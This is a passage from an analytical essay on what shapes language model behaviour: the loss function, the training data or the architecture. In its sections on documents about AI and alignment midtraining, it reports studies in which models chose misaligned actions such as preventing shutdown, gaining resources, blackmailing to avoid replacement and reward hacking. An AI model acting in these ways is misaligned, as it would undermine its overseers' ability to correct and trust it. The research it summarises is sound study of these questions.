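They also tested two models trained for reasoning. QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense texts. It often questioned its own answers because they weren't English, and it reached the length limit without settling on one. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought contained the same objection, but the model eventually decoded the one nonsense text it was given. It then failed to encode that text in five attempts, usually by swapping two letters. One text isn't enough to measure how often R1 fails, but the written objections are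 an unusually direct sign of a preference for probable answers.

We can't tell whether that preference comes from pretraining alone. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, notes that the model's developers probably filtered and sometimes corrected the reasoning examples they trained it on. The habit of checking whether an answer makes sense could come partly from those examples.

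Written reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports that when researchers forced R1 to answer one mathematics problem immediately, it repeatedly guessed numbers between 15 and 25, although the answer was 211. This is only one problem, and nothing shows that the guesses were especially probable text.

More recent evidence is less direct. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models did much worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, though many of the counterintuitive ones needed only elementary mathematics. Models with reasoning switched on generally held up better. The study suggests that some correct answers depended on recognizing familiar wording. But counterintuitive problems are also hard for people, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of probability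 the way the cipher tests do. It is not yet known whether the strongest models of 2026 still decode improbable sentences less accurately than probable ones.

### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and colleagues make a similar but more general argument, which explains false statements about rare facts without assuming any particular features of Internet text. Their proof links generating statements to judging whether a given statement is valid.

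Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Assume that the training text contains no errors, so that the source $p$ produces only statements in $V$. A pretrained model $q$ may still give some probability to errors, and $q(E)$ is how often it generates one. To turn the model into a judge, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements come from the source and half are errors picked at random. If $\varepsilon$ is the share that it misjudges, then

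$$q(E) \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability the source gives them. It is a simple measure of poor calibration.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates errors. Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the source's output. These statements are below the threshold, so a well-calibrated model must also give roughly a tenth of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because each has at most $1/|E|$. The rest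 must go to errors.

The argument depends on the loss function through $\delta$. If the model's probability for every statement above the threshold is multiplied by a factor $s$, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the slope of the population loss with respect to $s$ has size exactly $\delta$ at $s = 1$. $\delta$ should therefore be small in a well-trained network flexible enough to make this adjustment, by the same reasoning about post-processing that Błasiok and colleagues used. Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

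The judge has to fail on birthdays that weren't in the training data. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't distinguish the correct date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the examples in a sample are of a kind that occurs only once, the next example has roughly a 20% chance of being of a new kind. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once therefore indicates roughly what share of questions will concern facts that never appeared.

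For $N$ training examples, of which a share $\mathrm{sr}$ are facts that occur exactly once, the resulting bound for birthdays is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{364} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta,$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples, a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples the bound is only about 8%, because the third term is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate close to $\mathrm{sr}$ or below it, so for large samples the bound can't be much improved.

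The loss function determines the form of this bound, and the data determine its size. Suppose the same network is trained with the same loss function on two collections of 100 million birthday statements. In the first, a fifth of the statements are about people who appear only once, and the network must make errors in at least 18% of cases. In the second, everyone appears many times, and the bound falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. GPT-4's scores of 99% and 23% on birthdays are consistent with this, although McCoy and colleagues counted how often web pages mention each person, not how often they give the birthday.

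In the simpler model that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, the data even determine what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, explains that a "fact" in this model is any statement the source can produce. By that definition, a language model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

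The bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to move in this direction, because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty in the test instructions, for example nine points off for a wrong answer and one point for a correct one, so that guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. If they are right, released chatbots invent birthdays because of how developers score models as well as because of pretraining, and changing the scoring could reduce these errors without changing the pretraining loss.

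## The view that the data matter far more than the objective

McCoy and colleagues needed counts from web text for each of their specific predictions, which suggests that the text may matter much more than the training task. Rohin Shah had drawn a similar conclusion in July 2021 while discussing the scaling hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on a simple objective develop sophisticated abilities if they are large enough and their data are diverse enough.

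Shah's reasoning is in a comment under that month's issue of the Alignment Newsletter. The comment quotes the issue's conclusion and then elaborates on it, so he almost certainly wrote the comment.

### Shah's argument

Shah first argues that a method of building aligned systems can compete with other developers' methods only if some part of it uses pretraining, because pretraining gives strong capabilities from abundant and nearly free text. That part could be a second model that scores the main model's behaviour.

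He then claims that for any reasonable pretraining objective there is some dataset, possibly a bizarre one but of feasible size, that would produce an aligned model without further training. He gives three reasons:

- Each data point constrains the network's weights. If there are more data points than weights, they should roughly determine the weights, as N independent linear equations determine N unknowns.
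- Choosing an objective takes tens of bits of information, whereas a dataset contains millions.
- A developer who had an aligned model could generate text with it and train a new model to predict that text. The new model would probably be aligned too.

He concludes from this that if developers don't control the dataset, their choice of simple objective mostly doesn't matter, because the resulting models will be roughly similar.

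Shah uses this conclusion against the idea that a language model is "trying" to predict the next word. A model with that aim might manipulate people into becoming more predictable to make its later predictions more accurate. But developers could have trained the same network to fill in masked words, and by the same reasoning it would then have a different aim and behave differently in unfamiliar situations. If the choice of objective hardly affects the model, most of these forecasts must be wrong.

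### Whether more bits mean more influence

Shah is right that the data contain far more bits. Picking one objective from a list of a thousand takes about ten bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one token contains at most about 16 bits. At that rate, the 500 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining contain up to about 8 trillion bits.

But the number of bits needed to specify an ingredient doesn't measure how much the result would change if the ingredient were different. Suppose a model is a single number, fitted to three million recorded values, of which a third are 1, a third are 2 and a third are 9. The best number is the mean, 4, if the loss function is squared error, and the median, 2, if it is absolute error. Choosing between these loss functions takes one bit and listing the values takes millions, yet switching from squared to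 absolute error halves the answer. With absolute error, replacing every 9 with 900 would leave the answer at 2.

The argument about constraints has a similar gap, because a data point constrains the weights only through the objective. The sentence about Tom Cruise's mother, for example, would train a right-to-left network, but not a left-to-right one, to predict "Tom" from the words after it. Tice and colleagues used about 80 tokens of text per weight. Even if that many tokens determined the solution for each objective, the two solutions could still be quite different.

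In reinforcement learning, a few bits seem to have a large effect. A model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit indicating whether it succeeded. Pretraining on 100,000 tokens provides up to 1.6 million bits, while a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length provides one. Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that reinforcement learning still produces large gains within hundreds or thousands of steps, and sometimes within ten.

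Millidge considers whether the text the model writes could explain this. Developers can train a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token, which uses much more of the information in them. He reports that this works less well than reinforcement learning and concludes that the objective makes the difference. Most of the bits in pretraining help predict words that have little to do with success at the task, whereas the single bit of reward concerns only success.

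He calls the essay speculative and gives no measurements. The comparison is imperfect, because reinforcement learning uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. He also thinks the method works only on a model that pretraining has already brought close to the desired behaviour, since a few bits could never teach a network a language from scratch. His account therefore undermines the inference that whatever supplies the most bits has the most influence, but it still treats pretraining text as essential.

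Another commenter on the newsletter raised a more basic objection with an analogy from the theory of computation. Universal computers can all run the same programs, but a program that is short on one may be long on another. Similarly, a suitable dataset might exist for every objective but be much easier to find for some than for others. If one dataset in ten led to an aligned model under one objective and one in a thousand did under another, Shah's existence claim would be true for both, but a developer who couldn't control the data should strongly prefer the first objective.

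Shah agreed. He still thought the pretraining objective basically doesn't matter for alignment, as long as it is reasonable, but added, "I don't think the argument I've given establishes that." He had already said this was probably the weakest step in his argument. The claim therefore needs support from experiments.

### Models that converge on their data

James Betker offered informal evidence for this view in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He writes that nearly all models with enough weights converge to the same point if they train on the same dataset for long enough. He reports that large image generators with quite different architectures produce the same images, and that models that generate an image piece by piece produce the same images as models that gradually remove noise from one. He concludes that the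 dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that a name like "ChatGPT" refers to a dataset.

The comparison between piece-by-piece generation and noise removal is particularly relevant because those models also differ in their training objective. However, Betker gives no measurements, and the images he describes are presumably typical of the training data. We would expect models to converge on typical cases anyway, since any two models that closely match the same source must resemble each other. This expectation fails where real models are far from matching the source, as with Papadopoulos and colleagues' factoring network.

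Millidge thinks the shape of scaling laws comes mainly from the data. These laws describe how a model's loss falls as its size, amount of training data and computing power increase. They are usually power laws, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the reducible part of the loss by a fixed factor.

His explanation starts from the covariance matrix of the data, which records how strongly different features vary together. Its eigenvectors are independent patterns in the data, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation its pattern explains. In natural text and images, a few patterns explain most of the variation, and the eigenvalues of the rest fall off as a power law. Linear networks provably learn the patterns with large eigenvalues first. If other networks do roughly the same, a larger network or a longer run will learn more of the patterns with smaller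 eigenvalues.

To see how this produces a scaling law, suppose that learning the $k$-th pattern lowers the loss by $1/k^2$. After a network has learned the first $n$ patterns, the loss it could still remove is

$$\sum_{k>n}\frac{1}{k^2}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n},$$

so learning ten times as many patterns leaves a tenth of the reducible loss. If the $k$-th pattern lowered the loss by $1/2^k$ instead, the remainder would be $1/2^n$, which shrinks much faster than any power law. The same network would thus follow a different kind of scaling law on different data.

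Millidge says he is pretty uncertain about this view and offers it with several qualifications. The architecture must be flexible enough to capture the patterns, and older designs may not achieve even power-law scaling. The exact coefficients depend on the model as well as the data, which is why some newer architectures scale better than the plain Transformer. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better performance on particular tasks. Finally, he assumes that a pattern's eigenvalue is proportional to the reduction in loss from learning it. Whether that is true depends partly on what the network has to predict, so his argument depends partly on the objective.

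### Loss-to-loss curves

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the influence of data against that of several other ingredients. They used loss-to-loss curves. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint has one loss on one collection of text and another loss on a second collection or on a set of test questions. Plotting the two losses against each other for many checkpoints gives a curve, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted with the formula

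$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two losses, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest values that models trained on that text can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted numbers. A change that only makes training more efficient moves a model further along the same curve, while one that affects how progress on one kind of text carries over to another puts the model on a new curve.

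The study covers more than 6,000 checkpoints. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million weights each. Llama is a Transformer, while Mamba has no attention layers and carries information forward in a running state. They used two tokenizers and three collections of text, which were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4, and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. They also included published models from other developers. Because they could not train every combination, they compared models that differed in architecture, training text or tokenizer and matched in the other two.

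Changing the training text shifted the curves substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved them slightly. Changing the tokenizer had only a minor effect when loss was measured per byte, except in one group of published models whose curves were visibly different. Those models used the same weights to embed tokens and to predict them, which may explain the difference. Architecture had very little effect, and model size, context length, the learning rate and its schedule had almost none.

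The following losses are for models with about 420 million weights after 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
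| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Switching the architecture changed the average loss on test answers by at most 0.16, while switching the training text changed it by up to 0.87. The models trained on the Pile predicted general text best but did much worse on the test questions than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Some changes of text matter much less, and the average test losses for the Pile and C4 differ by only 0.05 to 0.10. Architectures also differ more on some individual tests than on average. Among the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, there was a gap of 0.46 between architectures on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

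These results support the view that data matter more than architecture, tokenizer and optimizer settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deliberately used only standard loss functions, so the results don't show how data compare with the objective. The researchers mention one unusual training method, gradually adding layers to a smaller network, that others found to change the relation between loss and accuracy.

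The curves also show little about how a model behaves. Suppose that once every 100,000 tokens, an AI character in a text either lies or tells the truth, and each time it tells the truth. One model gives the truthful word a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their losses on that word differ by 2.2 nats, but averaged over the whole text the difference is about 0.00002 nats per token, far too small to see on such a curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve have similar representations or behave similarly, and other researchers have found models with equal loss that behave differently.

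### Documents about AI

To measure conduct, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI system must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the system's own values. The misaligned action is always useful for a wide range of goals, for instance because it prevents a shutdown or gains resources.

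Tice and colleagues compared four models. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other. Tice and colleagues generated these documents from 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 of each kind per question. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and no synthetic documents were based on them. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

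| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column matters most, because training a model on thousands of documents about nearly the same situation as a question comes close to giving it the answer. The documents about aligned AI clearly improved the model's answers to the textbook questions. Those about misaligned AI had no effect on these questions, so the evidence that bad examples make models worse is weaker than the evidence that good examples make them better. The fall from 40% to 22% after filtering still suggests that ordinary web text contributes to misaligned choices.

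The model trained on aligned documents kept its advantage after all four models went through the same post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, this model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about misaligned AI also had a lower rate than the one trained on ordinary text, which would be unexpected if the models simply imitated what they read. In a summary of the work, Tice and colleagues say that benign further training partly undid the effect of post-training, moving the models back towards their earlier rates.

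Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining had a similar effect to including them throughout. The rate after post-training was 15.2% when they were added late and 13.2% when they were present throughout. Using the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The differences are large, but Tice and colleagues could do only one run per condition. They asked the models to choose between two written options because models of this size can't carry out long tasks with tools. The models' post-training also included no reinforcement learning.

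### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI tested both of these conditions in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), starting with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy got neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding but no safety training. They ended up about equally capable.

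On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences than in the original study. That order did not hold across seven tests of behaviour in chat. The two models trained on documents about AI got similar scores on five of them. The model with aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the model with misaligned documents on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model with no added documents on all seven.

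In tests where the three models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could solve only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI concluded that, outside the situations the documents described, further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. The researchers suggest that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in the text behaves. This fits the chat results, but they didn't test it.

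The study counts against the idea that a few hundred million tokens of stories can determine how a model acts. It is less informative about pretraining text in general, because OpenAI added the documents late, used only one kind of document and may have used too few. The reinforcement learning also introduced both new tasks and a new objective, so we can't tell which outweighed the documents.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens when later training conflicts with such documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that maximize profit. They then trained all the models to do the job on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

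When the motives later conflicted, a model that had been trained on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases in which the dispatcher put profit before the charter. The rate fell to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. So the amount of text is a poor guide to its influence, even when we compare one body of text with another, because a few examples that showed which motive to follow affected the model's choices more than a much larger number of documents did.

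The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training objective that came after them. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control when the model learned the ambiguous job by imitating example answers, but by only 8% when it learned the same job by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The model trained by reinforcement learning mostly chose profit whether or not it had been trained on the documents.

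Associations from earlier text can also interfere with new ones. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, can become misaligned more broadly. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added training documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations predictably, but that replacing existing ones this way is difficult. This is compatible with data having a strong influence, since the existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour presumably came from earlier text, but it makes the effect of adding particular documents harder to predict.

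### From data to internal structure

Results like these are hard to predict without a theory of what networks build from their data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment research needs such a theory. It proposes that patterns in the data shape the algorithms and representations a network uses, and that these determine how the network behaves in new situations. Small Transformers, for example, first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later more complex operations such as matching nested brackets.

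On this account, testing a model's outputs is not enough, because networks that do equally well on their training data may compute their answers in different ways. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think most current alignment methods work by changing the data in the hope of producing the right structure.

They use "data" broadly. They count reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements provide the reward, as a way of modifying the effective data distribution. Data are therefore important partly by definition, just as the objective is for writers who use "objective" to mean the whole training problem. Millidge would credit some of the same effects to the objective.

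Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also explain why suitable data might fail to produce an aligned model, using a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models such as neural networks. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which each possible solution gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples. After $n$ examples, the weight $Z_n$ of a solution and its close neighbours satisfies approximately

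$$-\ln Z_n \;\approx\; n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The solution with the smaller total gets more weight. With few examples, a simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one.

Suppose an aligned solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, misaligned one, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 10. The misaligned solution has more weight as long as $0.01\,n$ is less than $10\ln n$, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. After 1,000 examples, the two terms are 10 and 69, so the misaligned solution is overwhelmingly favoured. After 20,000, they are 200 and 99, and the aligned solution is overwhelmingly favoured instead.

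Developers don't train networks by Bayesian learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the extension to ordinary training as a hypothesis. If it holds, Shah's claim that some dataset would produce an aligned model needs an extra condition. Besides making the aligned solution the best predictor, the dataset would have to be large enough to overcome the network's bias toward simpler solutions.

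## The view that architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and scale cannot be left out

The third view starts from a learner's biases, such as a tendency towards simpler solutions. The loss function and the data determine what a model should predict on text like its training text. Many networks can make those predictions equally well and still disagree elsewhere, so the other training choices, such as architecture and optimizer, must affect which network a training run produces. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several theories and something else has to settle the choice.

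### Three ways to fit the same text

*Position* supports the argument with three cases. In one, a Transformer trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's often balanced the two letters even after openings such as "abaa", where the loss places no constraint on it. It never did so before training, and nothing would lead a network trained on other strings to balance the letters, so the data contribute as well as the inductive bias. But the data don't determine whether the network applies this rule to strings unlike any it has seen.

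Another case is in-context learning, in a source where every document follows one of several hidden patterns. A model that matches this source can infer the pattern from a prompt with enough examples and then answer a new question. *Position* constructs a second model that matches the source except after a few such prompts, where it swaps the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. Suppose these prompts occur in one text in a million, and the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The swap raises the loss by 0.3 ln 2, or 0.21 nats, on each of those texts, which averages to about 0.0000002 nats per text overall. Yet after every one of those prompts, the second model gives the wrong answer the highest probability. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't rule out such models, because longer prompts are rarer and mistakes on them add even less to the average loss.

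This proves only that the rival network exists, and real models do learn from examples in the prompt. A network that handled ordinary prompts well would probably need extra machinery to fail on just these few. But a preference for networks without that machinery is itself an inductive bias, and leaving the machinery out hardly lowers the loss.

In the remaining case, two models give identical predictions for every possible text and differ only in their weights. For example, a tiny network might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiply its input by their product. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. With a small learning rate, one step of further training changes the product in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. The same example therefore changes the second network's product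 about fifty times as much. Developers who fine-tune pretrained models, training them further on new material, could see such differences between models that had given identical results on every earlier test.

All this shows that the loss function and the data do not fully determine a model's behaviour. The behaviour they leave undetermined still may not change with the next architecture. If all the networks that developers use share a bias, a finding that depends on it will appear in every one of them and seem to come from the data.

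### Why every learner needs a bias

The general form of this point is older than language models. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with a person who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, based only on previous days. Over three mornings there are eight possible sequences. Any fixed rule for guessing gets all three mornings right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three and none right in one. Across all eight sequences, guessing that the past will continue therefore does no better than guessing the opposite.

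David Wolpert, who published theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats every sequence as equally likely, which amounts to assuming a world where learning is impossible. They defend the weaker claim that any method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such method does well. Every such method therefore has a bias that suits some situations and not others.

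They add that many standard methods take a second input besides the data. They call this input a model, meaning the set of candidate rules the method chooses from, not a trained network. For logistic regression, the set contains only S-shaped curves. Learning theory can show that a method does well compared with the best candidate in the set, but not that the set contains a good one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

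Applied to pretraining, this means that "lower the next-token loss on this text" is an incomplete instruction. The architecture supplies the candidates, and the optimizer affects which of them training reaches. The theorems don't show how much these choices matter for web text. They guarantee that any given learner fails on some source, but that source may look nothing like human writing. The original versions also count each answer as either right or wrong, and they may not hold for other loss functions.

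### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Researchers can measure what the loss does not determine by comparing models that have the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this with artificial text. They generated the text from sources whose true probabilities they could compute, such as a random grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss. They trained networks to restore hidden words until the loss was almost at this minimum. Then they fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal representations and measured how well it recovered the structure behind a sentence.

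Three changes affected the results although the loss stayed almost the same. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the source. Finally, a network with 235 million weights did worse when Liu and colleagues added a training term meant to make it less useful for later tasks. These are their results for the random grammar:

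| How the model arose | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful term | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row describes a hypothetical network whose only representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities. It predicts perfectly, but its representation is the least useful of the three. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't explain why ordinary networks have useful representations.

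Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Text is never fully predictable, so the training steps stay noisy even at the lowest loss, and the noise pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Training has more room to find a flat region in a larger network. On the grammar, their measure of sharpness fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the networks grew, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. This is suggestive, but the proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the experiments used the AdamW optimizer. The correlation also doesn't establish that flatness makes the representations useful.

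Two years later, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 next-token models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer and architecture, then gave them 12 tests. When they plotted scores against training loss, models of all sizes fell on roughly the same curve. A small model trained on more text scored about as well as a large model trained on less if their losses were equal. On four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

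The two results are probably compatible. Du and colleagues note that large language models are usually far from the lowest possible loss, whereas Liu and colleagues' theory applies only close to it. Du and colleagues also tested their models by prompting them, without any further training. The loss may be a good guide to what a network has learned while it still has much to learn from its text, and other differences may become visible only near the minimum. Some evidence doesn't fit this division neatly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller ones with similar loss, and a study in which a deep, narrow Transformer outperformed a shallow, wide one at equal loss. Du and colleagues also did not test fundamentally different architectures.

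Later evidence favours Du and colleagues on model size. In 2025, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on their loss-to-loss curves. But neither group tested prompts unlike anything in the training text, where models with equal loss can differ most.

Even if equal loss always meant equal performance, scale could still be a root of a finding. Imagine a corpus with a lowest possible loss of 1.7, on which a model with 1 billion weights reaches 2.3 after a certain amount of text. Suppose a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, closes a third of the gap to 1.7 and so reaches 2.1. If models score above chance on MMLU only when their loss is below 2.2, only the large model beats chance. Scale is therefore a root of this finding when the experimenter holds the text fixed, but not when the loss is held fixed.

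### Two findings about numbers

A test score doesn't show whether two networks represent something in the same way. Fu and colleagues compared how networks represent numbers, mostly using networks of about 300 million weights that they trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, varying one factor at a time. They looked at the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Each embedding is a list of 1,024 values that stands for a token before the network takes its context into account.

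They used two measures, one of which detects repetition. Write $v_n$ for the embedding of the number $n$. For a period $T$, the measure is the size of

$$F_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}\sum_{n=0}^{999} v_n\,\exp(-2\pi i\,n/T).$$

The exponential factor completes a circle once every $T$ numbers, so the terms reinforce one another if the embeddings vary with that period and mostly cancel if they don't. Fu and colleagues call the result a spike when it is much larger than at neighbouring frequencies.

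The other measure is how well a linear classifier can predict a number's remainder after division by $T$ from its embedding. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. The score, written κ, is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect classification, so a κ of 85.4 on the last digit means the classifier is right about 87% of the time.

Fu and colleagues prove that a remainder is readable only if the embeddings have a component with the matching period, but that such a component is not enough. In one construction, each number's embedding is a single value, five times its last digit plus $B$ times the number formed by the other digits, so 742 gets $5 \cdot 2 + 74B$. If $B$ is 0.03, numbers ending in 2 lie between 10 and 13 and those ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, so a classifier can easily separate them. If $B$ is 31, numbers ending in 2 are scattered from 10 to 3,079 among the others,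 and the best linear classifier does little better than guessing. The component with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on the average embedding for each last digit, and these averages are 5 apart either way.

Real models show the same split. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model trained on natural language, including GloVe and FastText, two older methods of representing words that are not language models. The spikes even survived when Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is. But these changes made the last digit much harder to read:

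| Change to a Transformer's training | κ for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Numbers cannot influence one another | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 28.8 |
| Numbers are random | about 0 |

A network seems to learn about the last digits of numbers partly from the surrounding words and partly from other numbers nearby. Fu and colleagues class limiting the context, or limiting the influence of numbers on one another, as a change to the data. But both changes left the tokens as they were and only restricted which of them the network could combine, so we could just as well call them changes to the architecture.

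The architecture and the optimizer also mattered when the text stayed the same. The next table compares a Transformer with three designs that use a running state instead (Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the much older LSTM). AdamW and Muon are optimizers.

| κ for the last digit | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
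| LSTM | about 0 | not reported |

The component with period 10 was stronger in the LSTM than in the Transformer, but the LSTM's embeddings varied so much within each group that the classifier could not identify the digit. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, κ rose to 39. Nearly all large language models have residual connections, so someone who compared only those models would find readable last digits in all of them and might credit the data, although this shared part of the architecture is also a cause.

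To test the tokenizer's effect, Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition instead of web text. On sums of six-digit numbers, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became readable in the networks' representations when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit groups, but not when most numbers were single tokens. With three-digit groups, the network has to add in a system that returns to 000 after 999, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. Single tokens don't impose this constraint, so the network can use other methods. In a similar experiment with sums up to 999, the representations even differed between runs with different random seeds.

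The spikes and the readable last digits therefore depend on different things. Ordinary number frequencies are enough to produce spikes, presumably because people like round numbers. A model can have the spikes without attention or next-token prediction. This does not show that the frequencies are a root, which would require training a model on text in which all numbers are equally common and checking whether the spikes disappear. Other causes are also possible, since networks trained only on nine-digit sums had the same spikes. Readable last digits have several roots, including the link between numbers and words, the architecture, the optimizer and, at least in arithmetic, the tokenizer.

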